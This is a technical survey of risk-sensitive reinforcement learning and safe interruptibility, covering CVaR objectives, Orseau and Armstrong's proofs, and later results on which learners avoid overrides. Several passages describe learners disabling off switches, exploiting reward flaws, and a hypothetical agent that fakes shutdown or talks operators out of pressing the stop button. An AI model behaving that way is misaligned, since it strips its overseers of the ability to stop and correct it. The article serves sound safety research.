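# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and the incentive to avoid interruption

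## Interruption, return and objectives that weigh bad outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The standard version maximises average total reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning instead gives extra weight to bad outcomes, which suits fields like farming or medicine, where one disaster can outweigh many good results. AI safety researchers separately study what happens when a human operator sometimes has to stop the learner partway through. A stop can reduce the learner's reward, so the learner may pick up habits that make stops rarer, even disabling the off switch. This raises the question of whether a risk-sensitive learner would count a stop among its worst outcomes and so have more to gain from avoiding it.

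*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing. If each job is treated as a separate run, which simplifies the paper's set-up slightly, going outside is worth 1 without the shutdowns and 0.5 on average with them. A learner that counts the shutdowns as part of its task will therefore learn to stay inside, even though nobody meant to teach it that.

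If it rains on only one trip in ten, a change Orseau and Armstrong do not make, a trip outside averages 0.9, so a learner that maximises its average goes out despite the shutdowns. A second learner has the same experience but is scored on the average of its worst tenth of runs. When it goes out, those worst runs are all shutdowns worth 0, which is less than the 0.6 for staying in, so it stays in. The scoring rule alone makes it avoid the only job in which it is ever shut down. How far this generalises depends on exactly what happens when the operator steps in and on when in a run the learner works out which outcomes are its worst, neither of which the example specifies.

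### Returns, Q-values and two ways of learning

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions; in the simplest case, the choice depends only on the current state.

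An episode is one run from start to finish. The return, written Z below, is the total reward that the learner collects in one episode, often discounted as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The return is random because conditions such as the weather can differ between episodes even when the policy is the same. A learner is risk-neutral if it maximises the average return, regardless of how widely returns vary.

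The Q-value of an action a in a state s, written Q(s, a), is the average return that follows if the learner takes a in s and then sticks to its policy. For the best possible policy these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over the possible next states. A learner that knows Q\* can pick the action with the highest value in its current state without planning ahead. The equation holds because the average of the averages is the overall average. *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023), a tutorial on risk in reinforcement learning, lists this "tower property" among the conditions for solving a problem one step at a time. Conditional value-at-risk, the score used in most of what follows, does not have this property.

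Two classic algorithms learn Q-values from experience. Each keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action, and after each step moves that estimate a little towards a target:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate η sets the size of each update. Q-learning takes the maximum over every action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses a′, the action the learner actually takes next. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy it follows, including the effects of that policy's mistakes.

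In a standard teaching example, a learner has to cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and one time in ten the learner moves at random. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so random moves sometimes send it over. Sarsa's values take the random moves into account, so it settles on a longer path further from the edge. It gets more reward than Q-learning during training, although its path would be the worse one if the random moves stopped.

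### Override and termination

An interruption is any intervention by an operator that stops the learner or takes over its actions. It can be an override, which replaces the learner's chosen action with another while the episode continues, or a termination, which ends the episode so that the learner receives no further reward.

In Orseau and Armstrong's formal treatment, a separate "interruption policy" overrides the learner's action with some probability at each step. They count this mechanism as part of the agent, not its environment, so that the training data look as if the agent had chosen the imposed action itself.

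Suppose the robot has walked to the warehouse door, a step that earned 0. Its current estimates at the door are 1 for going on and 0.2 for turning back, with γ = 0.9, and the operator makes it turn back. Q-learning's target for the walk to the door is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because it uses the higher estimate regardless of what the operator did. Sarsa's target is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, because it uses the estimate for the action the robot took, which was turning back. After enough interruptions, Sarsa's estimate for walking to the door falls, while Q-learning's does not. This is why Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions and ordinary Sarsa is not, as Orseau and Armstrong proved. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions in training, it comes to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

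Now suppose the operator ends the episode at the door instead. The end of an episode is usually treated as a state with a value of zero. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, call it a sink state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward. The target for the walk to the door is then 0 for both algorithms. Off-policy learning doesn't protect the estimates from the interruption, because there is no next action to take a maximum over. Unless someone changes the update rule, the termination affects the estimates as if it were part of the environment, much as the cliff does.

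Su and colleagues point out that the sink state, where the reward is zero, can be a goal when all other rewards are negative and an undesirable end when they are all positive. A robot that receives a reward of −1 at every step can therefore gain from termination, while one that receives +1 can lose from it. When termination can come at any time, its probability per step is called the hazard.

### Scoring a policy by its worst outcomes

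A tail-focused objective scores a policy by its worst outcomes, the lower tail of its distribution of returns. Take a robot that brings in a good box on 80% of its trips, for a return of 1, and a damaged one on 15%, for a return of 0.5. On the other 5% somebody shuts it down and it gets 0. Its average return is 0.875. (These numbers are an illustration and come from no paper.)

The simplest tail score is value-at-risk, or VaR. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) defines VaR at level α as the smallest value z for which the chance of a return at or below z is at least α. For the robot at α = 0.1, VaR is 0.5, because the chance of a return of 0 is only 5% and the chance of 0.5 or less is 20%. A weakness of VaR is that it doesn't reflect how far returns can fall below it. If a shutdown gave a return of −100 instead of 0, the VaR would still be 0.5.

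Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, the robot's worst outcomes are all the shutdowns (5%) and a third of the trips with damaged boxes (5%), so its CVaR is (0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 0.25. If a shutdown had a return of −100 instead of 0, the CVaR would be −49.75. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst possible return.

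For smooth distributions CVaR is the average of all returns below the VaR. With lumps of probability, as in the robot's case, that shortcut gives wrong answers. Averaging the returns strictly below 0.5 gives 0, and including those equal to 0.5 gives 0.375. Petrik warns against the shortcut and uses a definition that covers every case:

CVaR(Z) = sup over ν of { ν − E[(ν − Z)⁺] / α }

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so (ν − Z)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of a target ν. "Sup" means the highest value that any choice of ν can reach. Each target's score is the target minus 1/α times the average shortfall, so at α = 0.1 the average shortfall is multiplied by ten. For the robot, a target of 0 scores 0, a target of 0.5 scores 0.5 − 0.025/0.1 = 0.25, and a target of 1 scores 1 − 0.125/0.1 = −0.25. The best of these is 0.25, the same as before. Interruptions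 tend to concentrate probability on one low return, so the careful definition matters more here than in most uses of CVaR.

The entropic risk measure, by contrast, has no cut-off. It is defined as −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)], where β > 0 sets how much weight bad outcomes get. The score approaches the average as β approaches 0, and the worst case as β grows without limit. The robot scores 0.83 at β = 1 and 0.30 at β = 10.

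The entropic score does not scale in proportion to the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the robot's score at β = 1 from 0.83 to about 3, not 8.3, whereas CVaR rises from 0.25 to 2.5. A value of β is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, and there is no easy way to convert between β and α. The entropic measure does have the tower property, however, so a version of the Bellman equation works for it. Su and colleagues describe it as the only risk measure that combines this property with law invariance, meaning that the score depends only on the distribution of returns. The plain average and the worst case are its two limits. With discounting, the policy also has to depend on how many steps have passed, because in Petrik's version of the equation the effective β is multiplied by γ at each step, which makes the learner more nearly risk-neutral over time.

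### When to judge the tail

In a task with several steps, "the worst tenth of outcomes" is ambiguous, because the worst tenth as seen from the start of an episode differs from the worst tenth as seen from the middle, after some chance events have already happened. Gagne and Dayan distinguish three ways of handling this and use a small problem to show how the three differ at α = 0.1.

The learner starts in state A, where one option is a sure loss of 4. The other gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and leads to state B with probability 0.1. In B the learner can play safe and get 0, or gamble, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 2 with probability 0.1.

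Viewed from the start, a plan that avoids the sure loss and plays safe in B yields 0 with probability 0.1 and 2 with probability 0.9. Its worst tenth of outcomes is all zeros, so its CVaR is 0. A plan that also avoids the sure loss but gambles in B yields −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09 and 2 with probability 0.9. Its worst tenth averages (0.01 × −2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7, so the learner should plan to gamble.

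Now suppose the learner lands in B. If it recalculates the worst tenth of outcomes there, the gamble's worst tenth is a certain loss of 2, against 0 for playing safe. It therefore plays safe and drops the plan that scored best at the start. Gagne and Dayan call this the fixed approach because the learner applies the same α at every state to the full distribution of future returns. The approach comes from distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns that distribution for each state and not only its average. The learner abandons its own plans because it recalculates CVaR from this distribution at each step, although doing so is a natural choice.

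Economists and decision theorists call this time inconsistency. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage and given the history so far, the rest of the policy is still optimal.

Pre-committed CVaR evaluates the tail once, from the start of the episode, and commits the learner to the resulting plan. In the example, the learner gambles in B. One way to enforce the commitment is to change α after each chance event. From A, the worst tenth of outcomes all lie in B, so α should rise from 0.1 to 1.0 on arrival there. The learner should then maximise its average, and the gamble averages 0.7, against 0 for playing safe. Gagne and Dayan count the pre-committed version as consistent, while Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, lists a possible violation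 of consistency as the drawback of risk measures applied only to the total. Both are right, because a learner that carries the adjusted α with it keeps to its plan, while the same learner started in B with α = 0.1 will play safe.

Nested CVaR works backwards from the last step. It computes a CVaR there, treats that number as the value of the state, and applies CVaR again to those values one step earlier. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) explains that the fixed version applies CVaR to whole distributions of outcomes, while the nested version applies it to the single numbers produced by later CVaRs. In the two-stage problem, B is worth 0, the score for playing safe there. From A, the worst tenth of the risky option is then also 0, which is better than a loss of 4. The nested learner therefore takes the risky option, aiming for the 2, and plays safe if it lands in B,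 so it never has a reason to change its plan.

According to Su and colleagues, the best policies for CVaR of the total return depend on the history of the episode, with or without discounting, while nested CVaR has a best policy that is stationary, meaning it applies the same rule at every step and looks only at the current state.

An extension of the two-stage problem (not one that Gagne and Dayan consider) shows why history matters. Suppose that, with probability 0.8, the risky option in A gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. With probability 0.1 it leads to B with no reward so far, and with probability 0.1 it leads to B with a reward of 2 already collected. At α = 0.1, the best pre-committed plan gambles in B if it arrives with nothing and plays safe if it arrives with 2, for a CVaR of 0.7. A policy that depends only on being in B has to treat both arrivals alike. Its CVaR is 0.6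 if it always gambles and 0 if it always plays safe, and randomizing between the two does not help.

Under the CVaR formula, once ν is set, the learner needs to know only how far its rewards so far fall short of ν. In the example ν is 1, so a learner that arrives in B with a reward of 2 has already passed it and has nothing to gain from a gamble. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) says only that history-dependent policies "may be required" for pre-committed CVaR. They are not required in Gagne and Dayan's original problem, because only one route leads to B and so the state alone gives the reward so far.

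A learner can keep this record by tracking the rewards it has collected. Tracking the adjusted α instead, as in Gagne and Dayan's account, is less reliable. According to Petrik's tutorial, that kind of decomposition is optimal only for VaR. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines when a policy that chooses actions using a tracked risk level matches the best history-dependent policy. In one of its examples, the two match exactly at α = 0.5.

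Nested CVaR avoids the bookkeeping, because its recursion is the Bellman equation with CVaR in place of the average and the policy needs only the current state. But its caution compounds, because it applies CVaR at every step. Gagne and Dayan add a remote danger to their problem. Either action in B now has a 10% chance of leading to another state, which has a 10% chance of leading to a third, where the learner loses 5 with probability 0.1. A learner that takes the risky option from A meets that loss about once in ten thousand episodes, which barely affects pre-committed and fixed CVaR. Under nested CVaR, the loss of 5 is the worst tenth of outcomes in the third state, so that state scores −5. Reaching it is the worst tenth of outcomes in the state before, and so on back to A, where the risky option also scores −5. The learner therefore takes the sure loss of 4 and gives up an average return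 of about 1.8. A shutdown that needs several unlikely events in a row is a remote outcome of the same kind. Nested scores also depend on the order in which uncertainty resolves, so two policies with identical distributions of returns can receive different scores. Petrik calls the scores hard to interpret for this reason, as do Su and colleagues.

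## What the safe-interruptibility theorems prove and assume

Orseau and Armstrong proved their 2016 guarantees for risk-neutral learners. Whether similar guarantees hold for a tail-focused learner depends on the details of their definitions and proofs.

### How an interruption enters the model

Orseau and Armstrong build an interruption from three parts. The initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. It can return 1 when a signed message arrives from the operator, or when a robot's sensors place it at the edge of a cliff. The interruption policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, picks the actions while the interruption lasts, such as backing away from the edge or stopping all movement. The last part is a bound θ between 0 and 1, which changes over time and caps the probability of an interruption. At each step the learner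 follows the interruption policy with probability θ·I and its own "base" policy π otherwise. After a history h, it therefore takes action a with probability

INT(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

The cap exists because an operator who always interrupted in some situation could prevent the learner from learning where its own actions lead. But θ must rise towards 1 during training so that the learner eventually yields whenever I signals an interruption.

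In Orseau and Armstrong's paper, θ and I describe the chance that the learner complies once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that somebody presses it. At θ = 0.9, one press in ten does nothing even where I is 1. This is a drawback in a safety mechanism, and it is largest early in training, when a robot probably needs a working button most.

The benefit of counting the override as part of the learner is that the task stays the same. Each action has the same consequences as before, and only the choice of actions changes. Armstrong's earlier proposal kept the interruption in the task and gave the learner compensating rewards.

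### The definition

Suppose an interrupted learner has been running for some time and has the history h behind it. From here on, imagine that nobody interrupts it again. The best possible policy π\* would then collect an average return V(π\*, h), and the learner's base policy would collect V(π, h). The learner is safely interruptible in the strong sense if the gap

V(π\*, h) − V(π, h)

shrinks to 0 with probability 1 as training continues. It is safely interruptible in the weak sense if the running average of the gap shrinks to 0, which allows occasional lapses as long as they become rare.

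The requirement must hold for every initiation function and interruption policy, including perverse ones, but it need only hold for some schedule of θ that rises to 1. An operator may therefore interrupt for any reason and impose any behaviour, but must raise θ slowly enough for the learner.

Both policies start from the same history because, in a general environment, a learner can make mistakes that it can't undo, and it could then never match a policy that started fresh. A learner therefore passes the test if it does as well as it still can, even if its earlier mistakes have badly reduced the reward available to it.

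The optimal policy for the uninterrupted task passes trivially, since its gap is always 0. The policy that collects the most reward given the interruptions does not always pass, as Orseau and Armstrong show with a two-state task where γ = 0.5. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the learner there, while action a earns 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, a earns 1 and b earns 0. Interruptions happen only in state 2 and force the learner to take b.

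Without interruptions, taking a at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Once θ reaches 0.5, the same plan is worth less than

1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.5 = 1.75

where the last 0.5 is what the learner would get if every later step paid 1. Taking b in state 1 forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. So the policy that does best under interruption stays in state 1, and the gap between 2 and 1.8 never closes. Because θ has to rise to 1, no permitted schedule avoids this.

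A learner that stays in state 1 is also never interrupted again, so someone who checked only whether it complied with the button would find no failures.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

An override doesn't alter how the environment determines the reward r and the next state s′ from the current state and the action taken. Q-learning's target also doesn't depend on what the operator then imposes in s′. Overrides therefore affect which estimates the learner updates, and how often, but not the values towards which it updates them.

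The rest of the proof is a standard convergence argument. If the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, then its estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1. Over time, the base policy becomes greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it converges to the optimal policy and the gap shrinks to zero.

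The hard part is trying every action infinitely often. The learner explores by choosing at random with probability ε, which must shrink to 0 for the policy to become greedy. Meanwhile θ rises, and a random choice takes effect only if no override replaces it. In a state with m actions, the learner therefore tries any given action with probability at least ε(1 − θ)/m. Orseau and Armstrong set ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state so far and c and c′ are positive constants no larger than 1. This lower bound is then cc′/(mn), and because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the learner never stops trying any action. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², whose sum is finite, and the learner could stop trying an action while its estimate of that action's value was still wrong.

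This schedule is very slow in the worst case. Take two actions, c = c′ = 1, and an operator who presses the button on every visit and always imposes the action that the learner already favours. From the formula, the learner tries the other action about five times in the first 10,000 visits and about seven times in the first million. (Orseau and Armstrong do not work this out.)

Overrides do enter Sarsa's target, and Orseau and Armstrong show that its estimates converge to values that satisfy

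Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ θ I(s′) Q(s′, imposed action) + (1 − θ I(s′)) max Q(s′, a′) ]

In the two-state task, Sarsa's estimates reflect the interruptions. Its estimate for a in state 1 ends up at 1.75 or below, against 1.8 for b, so it learns to stay in state 1. Q-learning ends up with 2 for a and 1.9 for b, so it moves to state 2, where the operator will keep interrupting it.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. When the modified version updates an estimate, it draws a new next action from its base policy, ignoring any action the operator imposed. They call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible in the strong sense, given the same exploration condition. Its estimates converge to the same values whatever θ is.

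### An ideal learner in any computable world

Q-learning and Sarsa need a finite task in which the current state determines the probabilities of everything that follows. To see whether safe interruptibility depends on these conditions, Orseau and Armstrong studied uncomputable ideal learners, which serve as mathematical limits. The best known is AIXI, defined by Marcus Hutter, which plans with a prior over all computable environments. It is a poor candidate for safe interruptibility because it does not explore enough to become optimal in every one of them.

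Orseau and Armstrong adapted a learner that Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed for computable environments with no randomness. It goes through a fixed list of all such environments and acts on the first one that fits its history so far. At random times it also takes random actions for log t steps, where t is the current step. Orseau and Armstrong started these exploration periods with a probability of about 1/√t instead of 1/t, because the original rate would have limited θ, the probability of interruption, to 1 − 1/log(log t). The new rate allows 1 − 1/log t. At step one million, these limits are about 0.62 and 0.93.

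The proof is by contradiction. The learner rules out any environment that conflicts with its history, and it never rules out the true one, so after a finite time it settles on one environment. Suppose that environment is wrong and the learner's policy stays clearly worse than the best one. Then some sequence of actions would expose the error. Uninterrupted stretches of random action long enough to contain that sequence occur infinitely often, so the learner would eventually take those actions and rule out the environment. The result is safe interruptibility in the weak sense, because the learner never stops exploring and so continues to act suboptimally at times.

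Such thorough exploration is also dangerous. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites an earlier result that any learner guaranteed to become optimal in general environments must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including sequences that destroy it. An operator could block some of these sequences with the button, but only while θ is high enough for the button to work, and the safe-interruptibility proof depends on the button sometimes failing.

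### The next action in the update

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduces a set of small test environments from DeepMind, attributes the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to off-policy versus on-policy learning, a natural reading of the 2016 theorems. Safe Sarsa fits this explanation poorly, since it learns the value of its own policy and is still safely interruptible.

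Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the distinction does not predict which learners respond to overrides. They add an action-selection function P(a | π, s) to the ordinary Markov decision process. It gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are a special case. The function can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a neural network's internal activations and lets it proceed only if they look acceptable. It can also model damaged motors and errors from compressing a policy to fit small hardware.

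In an ordinary decision process, three standard formulations of the learning problem give the same answer: finding the policy with the highest average return, solving the Bellman optimality equation that underlies Q-learning, and finding a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values, as Sarsa does. When the policy's chosen action can be changed before it is executed, these formulations can give different answers. The third also has two versions, because "the next action" can mean either the one the policy would choose or the one executed.

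Langlois and Everitt's main convergence theorem covers all the step-by-step updates. The learners keep a table of estimates and update them towards r + γQ(s′, a′), differing only in the rule that chooses a′, which must converge over time. If the equation corresponding to that rule has a solution, the solution is unique and the estimates converge to it, provided the learning rates meet the usual conditions, which again require trying every action in every state infinitely often.

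| Learner | Next action used in the update | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (off-policy) | The one with the highest estimate | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa (on-policy) | The one its own policy picks | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa (on-policy) | The one executed | Avoids states where later overrides would cost reward, but ignores an override of its current action |
| Evolution strategies (on-policy) | None; it scores whole policies by their return | Adapts to overrides in any way that raises the return |

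Virtual Sarsa extends Safe Sarsa to the more general setting, and Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. They differ only in which action they use in the update, and that determines whether the learner has an incentive to avoid interruption. Langlois and Everitt ran an off-switch test in which the two learners that ignore overrides left the switch alone and the other two disabled it.

A second test shows more clearly how the responses differ. The learner chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the real task, it earns 2 for completing the task and 3 for exploiting the flaw. But a supervisor first checks what the policy would do in simulation, and if it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and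 the learner gets −3.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept aborting the task. Under the test's rules, this gives an average reward of about −2.6. Empirical Sarsa learned that the real task ends badly and chose the simulation, which averages 0.6. In the real task it would still try to exploit the flaw, because it compares a reward of 3 for doing so with 2 for completing the task honestly, as if nobody would intervene. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest average reward, 2.7, which completes the task honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task. Each learner reached its policy in all 100 runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite scoring lowest, because their misbehaviour is easy to see.

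Empirical Sarsa can also fail to converge. One of Langlois and Everitt's examples has a single state and γ = 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 earns 1 and returns to the same state, but if the policy always picks action 3, a supervisor replaces it with action 2. If the policy sometimes picks another action, action 3 has the highest value, at least 2.8, so a greedy learner moves to always picking it. The supervisor then steps in, the value of action 3 drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and action 1 becomes the best choice again. The learner can't converge because no policy is greedy with respect to its own values.

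All of this assumes that the training data record the executed action. Whoever sets up the training chooses what to record, and Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the attempted action makes the override part of the environment. In the warehouse example, the operator makes the robot turn back at the door. If the log records "turn back", Q-learning updates its estimate for turning back. If the log records "go on", Q-learning learns that going on leads back into the warehouse and lowers its estimate for going on, so it is no longer indifferent to being stopped.

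### Several learners at once

When several agents learn in the same environment, interrupting one changes the conditions for all of them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when the car behind is close. The rear car therefore learns to tailgate, so Adam can no longer brake safely even though he still has full control of his car.

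Optimal behaviour for one learner depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues dropped optimality from the definition. They require that the learners keep exploring every state and action as θ rises to 1, and that each update, given the current estimates, state and action, does not depend on θ. Q-learning meets this condition if each learner observes the actions of all the others, but not if each observes only its own.

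The counterexample has two learners, A and B, that each earn a reward of 1 when they choose the same action (0 or 1) and nothing otherwise. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1. If B currently favours action 1, then A earns a reward for playing 0 only when B is not interrupted and chooses 0 at random, which has probability (1 − θ)ε/2. A can't observe whether B was interrupted, so the interruptions affect A's estimates as if they were part of the game.

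The remedy is to signal to the learners when any of them has been interrupted, so that they can discard those steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works, but only because interruptions in their model depend on the current state and actions, not on the next state. Deleting whole episodes can bias the learner. The Alignment Forum post *removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which the operator interrupts every time the learner enters a particular state and then deletes the episode. That state vanishes from the data, so the action that risks entering it looks better than it is, and the learner starts to favour that action.

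### What the proofs take for granted

The theorems cover overrides but not termination. The proof for Q-learning needs a next state with a choice of actions, which a terminated episode does not have. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, which is impossible after a permanent shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers tasks in which shutdown is a final state that gives a reward of 0 forever. It shows that no single reward signal whose discounted sum an agent maximises can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across every such task.

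Hudson (2025) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the 2016 approach requires a model of the world that leaves out both the learner and the shutdown signal. This seems right about the learner, because nothing in a finite decision process of this sort represents the machine that runs the algorithm. It looks too strong about the signal, because the initiation function can depend on anything in the history, and El Mhamdi and colleagues treat the state of the stop button as something the learner observes.

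Every guarantee also holds only in the limit, so a learner that avoided interruptions for ten million steps and then stopped would still satisfy it. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a separate table entry for every state-action pair. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network may overfit to the states that interruptions lead it to, and they leave that case to future work. Their exploration schedules are slow because they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and they expect faster schedules to be enough in practice.

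A policy with memory can handle overrides badly even if it has no incentive to avoid them. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones whose policies carry a summary of past observations. They note that work on safe interruptibility covers interruptions during training but not those that occur when the trained policy is in use. In their simulations, an override degraded the drone's memory and raised the risk of collision after the policy regained control. Designs that tracked the override did better, and the best of them cut these collisions by 74%.

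A learner that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again can also be seriously wrong about the world. Ebtekar and Cohen consider an agent that plans as though its stop button did nothing. It has no reason to protect the button. But if it learns that its operators expect the button to work, and would scrap a machine that kept going, it may work out that it should pretend to shut down when they press it. It would get less reward while pretending, so it has a reason to talk its operators out of pressing the button or to gain power over them. A capable planner might reason this way, though Q-learning on a small table doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong exclude scheduled interruptions, such as one every night at 2 a.m., because the learner should prepare for those rather than act as if they will never come.

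They also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of deriving it from estimated values, can easily be made safe. Leike and colleagues listed one such family, policy gradient, among the methods that are not safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient algorithm, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with a selection function that mostly executes whatever the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their weight on the best action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies put most of their weight on the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its weight between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left its general behavior to later research.

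The theorems assume that rewards stay within fixed bounds, which keeps the estimates bounded and limits the noise in each update. This condition is mild, since any finite penalty satisfies it. The theorems depend much more heavily on averages. The definition takes the optimal policy to be the one with the highest average return, and the gap that has to close is a difference between two averages. The update rules also converge to equations that average over next states. A learner with another objective might settle on a different policy even in a task without interruptions, and it would then fail the test for reasons unrelated to interruption.

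## Whether the theorems hold for a tail-focused learner

A learner that applies its risk measure one step at a time, and updates towards the best action it could take next, learns the same values whether or not an operator keeps overriding it. Risk aversion therefore does not by itself break the protection against overrides. This follows from combining the 2016 theorems with later work on risk-sensitive learning, although none of the papers draws the conclusion. Other common designs lose the protection, and a tail-focused objective often makes the problem worse.

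### A risk measure inside the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation for the best policy takes an average over possible next states. A risk measure, written ρ, can replace that average:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ ρ[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

If ρ is CVaR at level α, the learner values an action by the worst fraction α of the states it may lead to, which gives the nested version of CVaR.

Suppose a robot walks to the warehouse door, earning 0 for the step, with γ = 0.9. Nine times in ten the door is open, a state worth 1, and otherwise it is jammed, a state worth 0.2. The walk is worth 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83 on average and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 under CVaR at α = 0.1. If an operator starts turning the robot back at every open door, neither value changes, because the best action there is still worth 1, so the CVaR learner's lower value reflects the risk of a jammed door and not the interruptions.

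Overrides do not appear in the equation, because they change neither the consequences of an action nor the set of actions that the maximum is taken over. Langlois and Everitt proved the version with averages by observing that the equation is the same with and without modified actions, and the same is true for any ρ. They call a tendency to steer towards situations with fewer overrides, for example by disabling an off switch in advance, an "adversarial state incentive". Learners that solve the ordinary Bellman optimality equation do not have this incentive.

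The equation also needs to have a single solution, or interruptions could affect which one the learner ends up with. A single solution is guaranteed if ρ is monotone (raising some outcomes never lowers the score) and translation invariant (adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the score). *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) requires both properties of any score it considers. CVaR, the entropic measure, the worst case and the plain average all have them.

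Suppose two tables of estimates differ by at most d in any entry. The best values in each next state then also differ by at most d, and by the two properties, so do their scores under ρ. Discounting reduces this difference to at most γd. Each pass through the equation therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two tables by at most γ, so only one table can satisfy the equation, and repeated passes converge to it from any starting point. When γ = 0.9, 44 passes remove at least 99% of the initial error. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) give this property for the entropic measure in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*. Without discounting, the argument fails and other conditions are needed.

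The definition of safe interruptibility needs a small change for a nested-CVaR learner. It measures the gap between two average returns, and such a learner may settle on a policy with a lower average even if nobody ever interrupts it. Replacing both averages with nested-CVaR scores fixes this. The exploration half of the 2016 proof then applies unchanged, because Orseau and Armstrong proved it for a learner that follows any table of estimates, whatever those estimates represent. The definition that El Mhamdi and colleagues use for several learners doesn't mention returns, so it needs no change.

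The drawback of this protection is that a learner ignoring overrides also ignores everything else that comes between its choice and the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that such a learner will not notice or avoid damage to itself. In the cliff example from the first section, the only randomness comes from the learner's own exploratory moves. A nested-CVaR version of Q-learning leaves these moves out of ρ, so at any α it learns the same values as ordinary Q-learning and walks along the edge, which is odd for a learner chosen for its caution.

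### Learning the values from experience

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to find the solution from samples. Ordinary Q-learning can use one next state at a time because it estimates the average of the sampled targets. The CVaR of a single sample is the sample itself, so averaging single-sample CVaRs gives the mean instead of the CVaR.

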